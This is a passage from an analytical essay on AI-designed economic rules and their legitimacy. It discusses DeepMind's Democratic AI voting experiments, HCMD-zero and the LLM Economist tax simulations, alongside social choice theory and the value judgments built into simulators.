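Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the designer's rule pays players roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it gives almost nothing back to players who contribute less than about half. In the example above, the player who gave one coin of four would lose most of the 2.3 coins that the liberal egalitarian rule pays. The designer's rule treats a poor player who gives two coins of four about the same as a rich player who gives five of ten.

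When everyone had ten coins, the rule overpaid generous contributors. Tacchetti and colleagues looked back on the experiment in 2025 and suggested that this helped players learn sooner that giving pays. Because the team gave the designer no memory, the rule depends only on the current round, which makes it fairly easy to describe.

### The results of the vote

Koster and colleagues then recruited 2,508 new people. Each group played ten rounds with an equal split, ten under the AI-designed rule and ten under one of its rivals, and then voted. The order of the last two sets of rounds varied between groups. The table shows the share of votes for the AI-designed rule. The first column of percentages comes from the published text. The other two were calculated by adding up the published vote counts for richer and poorer players, excluding groups in which everybody had ten coins. The last row comes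 from a separate experiment, described below.

| Rival | All votes | Richer players | Poorer players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 44% | 72% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 22% | 77% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% | 45% | 69% |

(The counts in the charts don't always match the text. Against the libertarian rule they come to 62.8%, for example. None of the differences changes which rule came out ahead overall.)

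The AI-designed rule beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian ones at every level of inequality, though nearly four-fifths of the richer players voted for the libertarian rule over it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority. They consider it less acute here because the disadvantaged usually outnumber the advantaged in real societies too, and they suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's training objective.

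The AI-designed rule's 54.5% vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule is the most important result, since that was the strongest rival. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of the lead comes from groups in which everyone had ten coins, where the AI-designed rule won 64.5%. With equal coins, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, and there is no starting inequality to correct. In the four unequal set-ups combined, the AI-designed rule won 51.8% by the published counts, a margin that chance could easily produce. Where the poorer players had only two or four coins, its share was 47.4%, which is not reliably different from half.

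The simulation had not predicted this pattern. According to a preprint by Koster and colleagues, simulated voters gave the AI-designed rule between 51% and 52% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. The simulation correctly predicted a close contest overall, but not the large win under equality or the disappointing result where inequality was greatest.

### What the players were choosing

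The voters were crowdworkers in the United Kingdom and the United States who signed up through the websites Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They could earn up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. The team recorded no personal details, so nobody can check how closely the voters resembled either country's population.

From the end of the first ten rounds, the players knew that they would vote and what the vote would decide, but not what the rules were or who had designed them. On screen, the referees were labelled "A" and "B", each with a colour and a symbol. The screen also showed how an equal split would have divided the fund and how the referee had changed that split. This might have made equality look like the natural starting point, although the AI-designed rule still won in extra trials in which players first spent a period under the libertarian rule.

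After voting, players answered questions about the two referees. The best predictor of a vote was which referee the player expected to be better for them personally. Players' views on fairness, cooperation and what was good for the majority also predicted votes, though less strongly. So players voted mostly in their own interest, as the team had assumed in its formula.

Koster and colleagues describe the vote as a majoritarian election, but a lottery decided the outcome within each group. A referee's chance of running the last four rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so if three players chose A and one chose B, B still had a 25% chance. Every vote therefore counted, and a lone dissenter sometimes won, which couldn't happen under majority rule. Nobody could gain by voting against their real preference, though with only two options that would also be true under strict majority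 rule. The "majority" in the results is a majority of all the votes pooled across hundreds of groups, and it never determined which rule a group played under.

The players in Democratic AI also could not propose or amend a rule, only choose between two finished ones. By contrast, in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026), an experiment without an AI designer, groups of five voted in each of 25 rounds on how to divide a similar fund. Saetra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, call the Democratic AI method essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning.

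### Against human referees

The designer had beaten three textbook principles, but people could invent something better. The team therefore trained 61 former players as referees to compete against it. They practised for up to an hour, including three full games with simulated players, and earned £2 for every vote they won. Each then divided the fund for a new group in which one player had ten coins and the others had four. The groups also played under the AI-designed rule, with a delay added before each decision so that its speed wouldn't identify it or win it votes.

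The AI-designed rule won 62.4% of the votes according to the published paper and 63.3% according to the preprint. The published chart shows 138 of 219 votes, or 63.0%. The human referees lost support mainly because they gave poorer players too little for contributing generously. They were also more reluctant to leave the richer player with a low payout.

The AI designer had an advantage over the human referees because it had trained on about ten million simulated games. Koster and colleagues reply that the referees had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment, and that they could remember what players had done in earlier rounds, which the AI-designed rule could not. But the referees were amateurs who worked alone and made each decision in about half a minute. The experiment did not test the AI's rule against one that a group of people had debated and revised. The players also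 didn't know which referee was human, and the researchers note that some might have preferred a person simply for being human.

### HCMD-zero

In the first version of the method, the researchers still chose which rules the designer had to beat. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, removed that choice. (The initials stand for human-centred mechanism design.) The designer begins with a random rule and competes only against copies of itself, in a cycle:

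1. Groups of people play two games under the same rule and vote for the game they would rather repeat. As the rule hasn't changed, the games differ only because people happened to behave differently.
2. Neural networks learn from these games to imitate both the contributions and the votes.
3. The designer improves its rule by competing for the simulated votes against a copy of itself.
4. New people play under the improved rule, and the cycle starts again.

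The method also replaces the team's voting formula with a network that learns to predict votes from every player's coins, contributions and payouts, so its predictions could in principle account for voters' concern for other players.

The repetition addresses what Tacchetti and colleagues call a paradox of the field. Designing a good rule requires an accurate model of how people behave under it, but nobody can observe that behaviour until the rule exists. Balaguer and colleagues found that their early models became worse at predicting people as the rule changed. After seven cycles, which involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000, further training brought no meaningful improvement.

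The final rule was much like the one from the first experiment, including the penalty for giving too little. In one situation where the richer player contributed nothing, the rule paid that player about 17% of the fund after the fourth cycle and 6.1% after the seventh. With new players, the final rule won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The method used about a quarter as many games as the original.

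Two different training methods led to similar rules, which suggests that the penalty did not come from the researchers' choice of opponent. But the researchers still chose the game, the participants and the principle of one person, one vote. HCMD-zero also subjects people to unfinished rules, starting with a random one. This is harmless in a game for small sums, but Balaguer and colleagues warn that their method is only viable where such exploration is safe. Participants who know that their votes train the designer might also try to manipulate it, and Tacchetti and colleagues see no guarantee that the training would withstand this.

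### From votes to other objectives

No independent team appears to have repeated the Democratic AI elections, although the data are public. HCMD-zero, the closest thing to a replication, came from the same group. Later work has moved away from votes. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), the objective is cooperation and a sustainable resource, and the players are simulated.

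The DeepMind group's next large experiment involved 4,952 people. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained the designer to maximize the total money that players took home. Four players depend on a shared pool of 200 units. Each round, a "manager" hands out some of it, and the players decide how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200, and the game ends if it runs out.

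When the manager divided the pool equally, only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. When it paid people in proportion to what they had last returned, 60% lasted, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who once returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under the AI manager, 65% of games lasted, and in over half of these all four players were still taking part. Players earned about 150% more than under the proportional rule, and the money was spread more evenly. The AI manager shared more equally when the pool was full. When the pool was low, it cut off people who returned too little, usually for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer.

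The researchers used these observations to write a simpler rule by hand. It mixes equal and proportional shares, with a weight of (R/200)²² on equal shares, where R is the size of the pool. When the pool is 90% full, that weight is only about 10%, so the rule stays nearly proportional until the pool has almost recovered. In one experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI manager, and the money was spread more evenly. Players later earned more in total under a retrained AI manager, but the money was again spread less evenly than under the simple rule.

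The retrained AI manager earned its players more money in total than the simple rule did, but they rated it clearly lower than other players rated the simple rule. Players under the simple rule found it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. Each group experienced only one manager, so the ratings were not a vote between the two. Players under the simple rule had also read a plain explanation of it, while those under the AI manager learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect the explanation, the simple rule's more equal results, or both.

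## Whether a vote or a welfare function makes a rule legitimate

Koster and colleagues trained their designer on votes partly so that researchers would not have to choose an objective for everyone else. Whether this makes the resulting rule more legitimate depends on whether people should accept a rule because it does the most good overall, as measured by a welfare function, or because they voted for it.

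### The two arguments

The case for a welfare function goes roughly like this:

1. A government owes something to everyone under its rules, including people who would lose any vote.
2. A welfare function counts every one of them.
3. It also takes account of intensity, so a large loss to one person can outweigh small gains to several others.
4. It is an explicit formula, so critics can see whose gains count for how much.
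5. A government may therefore impose the rule that scores highest.

The case for a vote starts from disagreement:

1. People disagree about what a good economy is, and about how to compare one person's gain with another's loss.
2. No expert has the standing to settle this for everyone else.
3. People who disagree as equals should each have the same say.
4. A vote gives them the same say, and nobody has to measure or compare their well-being.
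5. A government may therefore impose the rule that wins.

The welfare argument is weakest when it moves from knowing which rule is best to having the right to impose it. A doctor may know which diet is best for a patient, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to enforce it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue similarly in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that even if an AI system were wiser than the voters, its authority would have to come from people who authorize it as equals. Publishing the welfare formula doesn't provide that authority either, since somebody had to choose the formula.

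The argument for voting is also incomplete, because the authority of a vote depends on who voted and what they voted on. The crowdworkers in the Democratic AI experiment chose a rule for the last few rounds of their own games. Their votes are evidence about what other people might like but could not authorize a rule for anyone else.

### Small gains for two, a large loss for one

Suppose one tax gives Ann, Bob and Cal utilities of (10, 10, 1), and another gives them (9, 9, 8). Ann and Bob prefer the first tax, so it wins a majority vote. Compared with the second tax, they each gain one unit and Cal loses seven.

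*Optimal Voting* (2026) uses a family of welfare functions called power means, which raise each utility to a power p, take the average, and take the p-th root. Different values of p give most of the familiar welfare functions.

| Measure | (10, 10, 1) | (9, 9, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility (p = 1) | 7 | 8.7 |
| Nash welfare, the cube root of the product (p near 0) | 4.6 | 8.7 |
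| Worst-off person (p towards minus infinity) | 1 | 8 |
| Best-off person (p towards infinity) | 10 | 9 |

The first tax scores higher only when p is above about 2.9, and any p above 1 gives extra weight to people who are already well off. So nearly everyone who accepts these utilities as accurate would say the majority chose badly.

A defender of voting can ask where the utilities came from. If someone used the wrong unit for Cal and the true figures are 0.1 and 0.8, the totals become 20.1 and 18.8 and the first tax wins. Using the wrong unit doesn't change which tax has the larger Nash product, but misplacing Cal's zero can. If we add 100 to both of Cal's utilities, the first tax has the larger product. And if people report their own utilities, all three have a reason to exaggerate, whereas nobody gains by misreporting in a vote between two taxes.

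A rule that counts everyone's welfare can also leave someone badly off. If the alternative to (10, 10, 1) were (6, 6, 8), a utilitarian would choose the first tax because its total is higher, 21 to 20, even though Cal would get only 1.

### When there is no most popular rule

With three options, majority voting may fail to produce a winner at all. Here are three ways to divide 100 coins:

| Division | Ann | Bob | Cal |
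|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 45 | 0 | 55 |

If everyone votes for the division that gives them more coins, Bob and Cal choose Y over X, Ann and Cal choose Z over Y, and Ann and Bob choose X over Z. Each division loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered it. Whoever sets the order of voting can pick the winner. If X faces Y first and the winner then faces Z, Z wins. If Y faces Z first, X wins, and if X faces Z first, Y wins.

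These numbers are not a rare exception. When three selfish people divide a fixed sum by majority vote, every possible division, even an equal split, loses to some other one, because two of them can always vote to share out the third person's coins. An AI policy designer trained to win votes against a particular rival could therefore succeed every time without finding a rule that people prefer to all others, and one trained against copies of itself might keep cycling through the same rules.

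Real taxes leave less room for this because they usually treat people with the same income alike and change how much there is to divide. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that the median voter's favourite is the majority winner whenever the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their own favourite. A choice among flat tax rates may well meet these conditions. Seven-bracket schedules don't lie on a line, so Black's result doesn't guarantee a majority winner among them. Whoever chooses the rule class therefore helps to determine whether a majority winner exists.

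A welfare function can't produce a cycle, because it gives each option a number. If each person's utility is the square root of their coins, total utility is about 14.1 under X, Y or Z and about 17.3 under an equal split. But someone has to assume that the square root is the right formula and that Ann, Bob and Cal get the same utility from the same number of coins.

Cycles are one case of a more general problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. He asked for four things:

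- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, never cycles but fails the third condition. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, four voters rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. With two points for a first place and one for a second, b beats a by 9 points to 8. If c drops out, a beats b by four votes to three, though no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

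*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes testing whether, and how far, AI systems meet conditions like these. One is the majority criterion, which requires an option to win if a strict majority agrees on it, and which the Borda count fails, as just shown.

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings. A welfare function that sums utilities can meet all four conditions, suitably restated, but only if we can compare how strongly different people feel. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the strength of each person's feelings doesn't help without this comparison, which the argument for voting was meant to avoid.

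Votes are still meaningful despite the theorem, but a result can depend on the voting method as well as on what people want, so the method needs its own justification. One could ask the voters which method they accept. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, model people who care about how a group decides as well as what it decides, and look for decisions that most of them would find acceptable. But someone still has to choose how to combine the voters' views about methods.

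### Protecting people who lose the vote

In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues accept that training AI on majority votes risks a tyranny of the majority. They mention three possible safeguards: choosing stakeholders carefully, using more sophisticated voting rules, and using machine learning to help choose representatives by lot (sortition).

Sortition can make the voters more representative than a group of crowdworkers, but it does little to stop a majority from outvoting a minority, because a perfectly representative sample of a population split two to one is also split two to one. Choosing stakeholders instead can give an affected minority more seats, but somebody then has to decide who is affected and how many seats they get.

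Voting rules can help Cal directly, but they have drawbacks. A unanimity requirement protects Cal if (9, 9, 8) is already in force, but if (10, 10, 1) is in force, Ann and Bob can block any change. A lottery like the one in Democratic AI, where each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, would raise Cal's expected utility from 1 to 3.3, but it would sometimes impose a rule that most people voted against.

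Koster and colleagues themselves suggested adding protection for minorities to the designer's objective. For example, the designer could maximize votes only among rules that leave nobody below a utility of 5, which would rule out (10, 10, 1). Like a constitutional right, this floor is useful only if the majority can't lower it at the next vote. It also requires measuring Cal's well-being, which is a strong reason to define the floor by something easier to observe, such as income after tax.

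### What a count of votes leaves out

Saetra and colleagues object to the word "democratic" itself. Majority voting is only one part of democracy, they argue, and AI researchers have ignored the rest. They draw on several political theorists:

- Joseph Schumpeter thought that citizens' main job was to elect leaders, who would then govern and compete for re-election.
- Robert Dahl emphasized the organized groups that press the interests of different parts of the electorate.
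- For Jürgen Habermas, decisions should follow from the better argument, and people may change their minds as they talk.
- Chantal Mouffe holds that politics always involves power and conflict, and that some tensions should remain unresolved.

An AI policy designer that maximizes votes for finished rules includes none of this. Saetra and colleagues worry that people will believe the label, and that power will pass to the companies with the data, computing resources and expertise, creating a system they would call oligarchic.

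Legitimacy can't require a rule to satisfy all four theories, because they conflict. Schumpeter wanted citizens to leave governing to the people they had elected, while Habermas wanted them to keep debating it. Ordinary referendums also lack some of the features these theories call for, and a designer with a fixed welfare function lacks even more, since citizens don't vote at all.

The point about deliberation is harder to answer. Simulated voters copy the preferences people showed in a game without any discussion, and discussion can change what people want. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, asked 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Participants changed their views significantly, and more so when they joined a discussion with AI agents themselves than when an agent spoke for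 them. A designer trained on votes cast before a debate might therefore optimize for preferences that people no longer have.

Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the Democratic AI researchers, have since conceded much of the criticism. They write that training on votes offers "only a limited version of democracy", which overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope language models will help people reach agreement by talking as well as voting, and they suggest research on AI-designed rules is important for understanding the risks. This partly answers Habermas but not Schumpeter, since citizens can't vote an AI policy designer out of office unless an elected person is responsible for it.

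### Whether people want a say or a result

Whether having a say makes people more willing to obey a rule is a separate question from what gives the rule the right to be obeyed, and experiments can test it. *Outcomes or participation* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) reports one such experiment, the laboratory tax experiment mentioned earlier.

The 98 participants, mostly students in Trento, Italy, owed 30 of their 100 tokens in tax but faced no audits or penalties. They said which of ten public bodies, including the Red Cross, the army and the local tax authority, they would be comfortable funding. They then decided how much tax to pay under each of four ways of choosing who got the money.

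| How the recipient is chosen | Average tax paid, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.3 |
| The most popular body gets everything | 8.2 |
| The top three get a half, a third and a sixth | 10.9 |
| In proportion to support | 11.5 |

On average, participants were willing to give up between four and five tokens to avoid the random choice. Their willingness to pay depended mostly on the result they expected. It was about 1.4 tokens higher for each acceptable body among the three that a participant expected to be most popular. Participants who accepted none of the three would pay only about one token, which is not reliably different from zero.

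Engel and colleagues also report a smaller effect of participation for its own sake. Part of their evidence is that the differences in tax between the four regimes stayed exactly the same after they adjusted for how acceptable each person found the likely winners. But every participant decided under every regime, so adjusting for a fixed fact about each person could not have changed the average differences, which makes this evidence weaker than it seems. A more informative calculation implies that someone who accepted none of the ten bodies would still pay between 4.3 and 5.5 tokens more under the three voting regimes than under the random one. This is an extrapolation, though, because nearly everyone accepted the Red Cross or the hospital.

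Having more influence did not make up for disliking the results. If the same is true of real taxes, letting people vote on an AI policy designer's objective would do little to make them accept a tax they think is bad.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Voice and Punishment* describes an online survey experiment in 50 countries, in which people had more favourable attitudes to paying tax if they could first tell the government how to spend the money. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* describes an experiment with participatory budgeting in Freetown, Sierra Leone, that measured what people actually paid. Taking part durably raised people's belief in the government's legitimacy, but had no overall effect on whether they paid their taxes. Payment rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among everyone else.

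### Letting people set the objective

Several research teams have looked for a middle way, in which people shape the objective and a computer works out what follows from it.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each built a computer model of their own views on who should get a donation and how far volunteers should have to drive. For each donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings into a recommendation for staff. Participants trusted the result and thought it fair. On past data, the system distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Because it uses a Borda count, adding an unpopular recipient to the list could still change which of two others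 ranks higher. Saetra and colleagues also criticize this project for combining people's opinions without giving them a way to change one another's minds.

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, let people say how much they care about inequality. Instead of adding up utilities, the designer adds up

v = u − α × D − β × A

where u is a person's own utility, D is how far others are ahead of them, and A is how far others are behind. (Both D and A are totals divided by the number of other people.) Each person supplies their own α and β.

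In the earlier choice between (10, 10, 1) and (6, 6, 8), the first tax has the higher total utility, 21 to 20. If everyone has an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the totals of v are 18.3 and 19.4, so the second tax wins. The group loses 1 in total utility but gains 1.1 when the total reflects what its members say they care about. Ann and Bob each fall from 10 to 6. Shirali and colleagues prove that the group's relative loss grows at most in proportion to its members' aversion to inequality, however large the group is. A single person's relative loss can be much larger, and in the worst case it grows with the number of participants. The designer still decides which concerns people may express and that everyone's values should be added up.

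Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose in *Position* that people vote on the objective and leave the search for rules to AI, a plan they call Social Environment Design. People vote again after living under the rules for a while, and the rules can change only by a limited amount in each round. The team published code for a game in which players pick apples and pay tax on them, but no experimental results.

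Zhang and colleagues suggest that voting on objectives could avoid the tyranny of the majority. Their examples of objectives are total utility, Nash welfare and the utility of the worst-off person, and all three favour (9, 9, 8) over (10, 10, 1). Cal is therefore safe whichever one wins, but only because of which objectives are offered. If the utility of the median person were also an option, Ann and Bob could vote for that and get (10, 10, 1). Voting on objectives can also bring back cycles if voters are selfish and three objectives lead to the divisions X, Y and Z.

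The apple game avoids cycles by using an average. Its objective mixes the total harvest with the worst-off player's harvest, and weights the total by the average selfishness of the simulated players. With real voters, an average would reward exaggeration. If three people want weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, but the third can raise it to 0.57 by asking for 1. Using the median would remove this incentive for voters who only want the weight to be as close as possible to the one they prefer.

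People can also have a much smaller role. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), members of the public rate policies from 1 to 7, and a formula combines their ratings with other terms, such as cost, to score each policy. Whoever writes the formula decides how much the ratings can affect the score.

### Asking people in their own words

In most of these designs, people respond to options that someone else has written. Language models make it possible to ask open questions instead. Revel and Pénigaud sketch a tool in which people write down their views privately while a model offers them facts and opposing arguments. The model then summarizes where the group agrees and disagrees. The summary could include a question that no official had thought to ask.

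But Revel and Pénigaud firmly oppose using such summaries to make binding decisions, for three main reasons. Voters can see that each ballot counts once, but nobody can check that a language model gave every person's text equal attention. A language model also can't be held responsible for its answer the way an elected official can. And if people come to believe the system is wiser than they are, they may stop feeling entitled to disagree with it.

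The worry about equal treatment has some experimental support. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and negotiated a budget. The final budget was closer to what a person wanted if their agent was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if it spoke later. The result also depended on which company's model the agent ran on, whereas none of these factors affects the weight of a ballot. In the part of the study with real participants, most preferred taking part themselves to being represented by an agent, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI system.

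### What each design can authorize

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes several levels of power that an organization can hand over to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the process only informs whoever is in charge. At the next, it produces a decision that takes effect unless they veto it, and above that the decision is binding. At the highest levels, binding processes start automatically under set conditions, and people also control how and when to use them. The scheme was written for decisions on AI but can also be applied to taxes. A binding decision needs a good method, and the people it binds must also have had a fair chance to take part.

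| Design | What it could authorize | What it could not authorize |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare function chosen by experts | A recommendation | A binding rule |
| Vote between two finished rules | The winning rule, for the public that voted | A claim that no other rule would be more popular |
| WeBuildAI | Routine decisions in an organization whose members took part | Rules for people who had no model |
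| Participatory objective design | A choice among rules, once people accept the list of concerns and the way of adding them up | The list or the adding up |
| Social Environment Design | A search for rules that serve the winning objective | A tax that voters have not seen |
| AI summary of people's views | Topics for debate, or options for a later vote | A binding decision |

A legislature could fill some of these gaps by voting first on the objective and then on the finished rule. The second vote matters because people who support "equality" in general may reject the particular tax the search produces. But they would judge that tax partly by its predicted effects, and those predictions come from a simulator that none of these designs puts to a vote.

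## Value judgments inside simulators and agent models

A simulator's results read like plain forecasts of how many hours people will work under a given tax and how much they will have left to spend. To produce these forecasts, modellers have to decide who lives in the simulated economy, what these people want, how strongly they react to taxes, what the government does with the revenue, which harms lower the score and when the simulation ends. Data could settle some of these questions, but others are moral choices, and modellers often make both kinds of decision at once.

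### The LLM Economist

The *LLM Economist*, by a team based mainly at Princeton University, is a useful case because its simulated people are language models instructed in plain English. In the main experiments, 100 workers each choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The team drew the workers' earning power from a distribution fitted to 2023 US census data. Each worker is a copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a short biography in its prompt. One is a 32-year-old startup founder for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". Another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more.

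Another copy of the model is the planner. At the start of each tax year, it can move the rate in each of the seven federal brackets by up to 20 percentage points. Its objective is

W = u₁/z₁ + u₂/z₂ + … + uₙ/zₙ

where u is a worker's utility and z is the worker's income before tax. Utility rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked. In one version, it also falls by a fixed penalty if the worker is dissatisfied with the tax. A language model makes that judgment from the biography. For example, the founder, on about $180,000, is satisfied because the tax leaves 68 cents of the next dollar, against a target of 65, and takes about 22% of total income, against a limit of 25%.

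In this version, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than the 2024 US federal rates. The team then tried small changes to the planner's taxes and kept the best result, which it calls a Saez schedule. This schedule scored 114% higher than the federal rates. The paper's abstract says that the planner improves on Saez's taxes, but the Saez taxes scored higher in both of the team's direct comparisons, one with the penalty and one without.

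A gain of 93% is very large for a change in tax rates, and the penalty may account for much of it. The team set the penalty to halve a worker's utility when the tax differs by one bracket from what the worker wants. Removing the penalty therefore doubles that worker's utility, even if income and hours stay the same. In the team's example, one worker began about 30,000 units below the level without a penalty, and the final taxes closed nearly all of that gap. The reported totals don't separate this effect from gains in income or leisure.

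### Who is in the economy and what they want

The team sampled characteristics such as age and occupation independently of one another, so the simulated population could have the right share of women and the right share of engineers but the wrong share of women among engineers. This matters for any tax that falls mainly on people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as older workers in low-paid jobs.

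The paper prints eleven sample biographies, ten of workers and one of a retired school principal. None describes someone who is unemployed, too ill to work or at home caring for a relative. The objective is also undefined for people without earnings, because it divides by income before tax, and the weight grows without limit as income approaches zero. Anyone who wanted to include them would have to choose their weight by hand. The simulator that Mi and colleagues trained on survey data similarly predicted far too few people out of work.

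In the AI Economist, workers care only about earning coins and avoiding effort. The LLM Economist's biographies add opinions about tax, and the penalty makes those opinions count toward welfare. If the founder resents a tax, the planner loses points for the resentment as well as for the money the founder loses. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting preferences about what other people should have. If the teacher's view that the rich should pay more counts as part of the teacher's well-being, it adds to the weight of everyone who would gain from such a tax. One could reply that resentment is a real form of unhappiness, but then somebody has to decide how much it counts. The LLM Economist's team set the target of one half and let language models choose the size of the penalty to match.

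### How strongly people respond to tax

Tacchetti and colleagues note that optimal tax rates can vary from about 20% to about 80% depending on the assumed elasticity. In the top-rate formula used earlier, with a at 1.5 and no weight on top earners, elasticity alone would have to rise from 0.17 to 2.7 to lower the rate from 80% to 20%. A 2012 review by Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz put the best estimates of elasticity between 0.12 and 0.40, which give top rates of 85% and 63%. With an elasticity in that range, a 20% rate requires different assumptions about welfare weights or the distribution of incomes.

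Simulators can produce much higher elasticities. When Zheng and colleagues measured the elasticity in the AI Economist's four-worker economy by the usual statistical method, they got about 0.87. Yet Saez's formula produced the best results there when they assumed an elasticity of about 3. In the top-rate formula, again with a at 1.5, that is the difference between 43% and 18%. (The simulator has its own distribution of incomes, so these two rates are only illustrative.)

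The team attributes much of the mismatch to trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the most skilled worker buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although their incomes are far from that bracket. The usual elasticity leaves out this effect. Whether a simulator includes trade between rich and poor therefore affects how much a tax on the rich seems to harm the poor.

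Modellers also have to decide what high pay represents. In the 2020 version of the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues treat the coins a worker gets for a house as the outside market's valuation of it, so society loses that value when a builder works less. In 2014, Thomas Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva considered the possibility that lower taxes encourage executives to bargain harder for pay at other people's expense. Suppose the total elasticity is 0.5, a is 1.5 and top earners' welfare is given no weight. If the whole response is a change in useful work, the best top rate is 57%. If bargaining accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5, the best rate is 83%, even though reported income responds to tax in the same way in both cases.

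### What the money buys and when the clock stops

In both the AI Economist and the LLM Economist, the government returns all revenue to the workers in equal cash payments. With 100 workers, an extra $1,000 of tax from one of them becomes $10 for each, whether they are ill or healthy. The government builds no roads and runs no schools or hospitals, so the simulators can't show that a higher tax would be worth paying to fund them.

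The simulated government in the LLM Economist doesn't spend anything, but some workers judge taxes partly by how the money is spent. One biography describes a civil engineer who accepts taxes as long as the money visibly improves roads, schools and hospitals. The founder's reasoning includes the complaint that government spending "still feels inefficient". A worker could therefore in principle lower the planner's score by being dissatisfied with spending that doesn't exist.

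The length of a simulation determines which consequences can count. The AI Economist runs for 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods, and the LLM Economist runs for about 23 tax years. Skills never change in either, so the score would be the same even if a tax discouraged people from training for better jobs or helped poor families keep their children in school. The LLM Economist's comparisons also measure welfare after workers have settled into a new routine, which leaves out whatever they lose while adjusting.

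When modellers stop training the simulated people can matter too. Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, compared several AI policy designers in simulated economies, including two in which people share a natural resource. They trained the simulated people for just long enough to show certain rational behaviours, including overharvesting the resource when nobody regulated it. Real communities don't always do this, and Tacchetti and colleagues point out that many have developed their own norms for grazing, fishing and irrigation. An AI designer trained on simulated people who always overharvest will learn that regulation helps, partly because the modellers trained those people until they overharvested.

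Gasztowtt and colleagues also replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observes with constants, and the planner scored as well as before. Apparently, that economy has no events, such as recessions, that call for a change in taxes.

### Elections among simulated citizens

In another version of the LLM Economist, the workers vote at the end of every tax year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. Candidates write platforms to win votes. One candidate reasoned that lower rates on middle incomes and a bigger research rebate would attract founders, while a small increase for the highest incomes would not put off teachers.

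With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as planner and kept the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Each new planner reset the taxes, and welfare jumped after a good choice and drifted after a bad one. The team reports that these elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax when people's preferences differ.

The three-worker result is a useful warning about majority rule, although language models were trained on a great deal of writing about the tyranny of the majority and may partly be repeating it. But none of these votes could authorize a tax on real people. Suppose a simulation perfectly predicted every citizen's vote in a referendum, and the government cancelled the referendum and imposed the winning tax. People would get the tax they would have chosen, but without having voted for it or had the chance to hear the campaign,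 change their minds or refuse to take part. Nor would they have given the government permission to act on a prediction.

A defender might appeal to hypothetical consent, which Engel lists among the grounds philosophers have offered for a duty to obey, with Rawls as the example. Dworkin replied to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If people would agree to a tax under fair conditions, that may be a good reason to think the tax is fair, but it doesn't follow that a government may impose it without asking them.

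Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot are harder to distinguish from simulated agents, because they also can let a small group decide for people who never voted. But assembly members will live under the decision, and they can question experts, object to the agenda and explain their decision to their neighbours afterwards. A simulated teacher will not pay the tax, and no actual teacher has chosen the language model to represent them.

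### Different people in the simulator, different rule

A further Democratic AI experiment is the clearest evidence that the choice of agent model can change who benefits. Koster and colleagues trained a second designer the same way as the first, but with simulated players that maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people. Then 736 new participants played under both designers' rules and voted.

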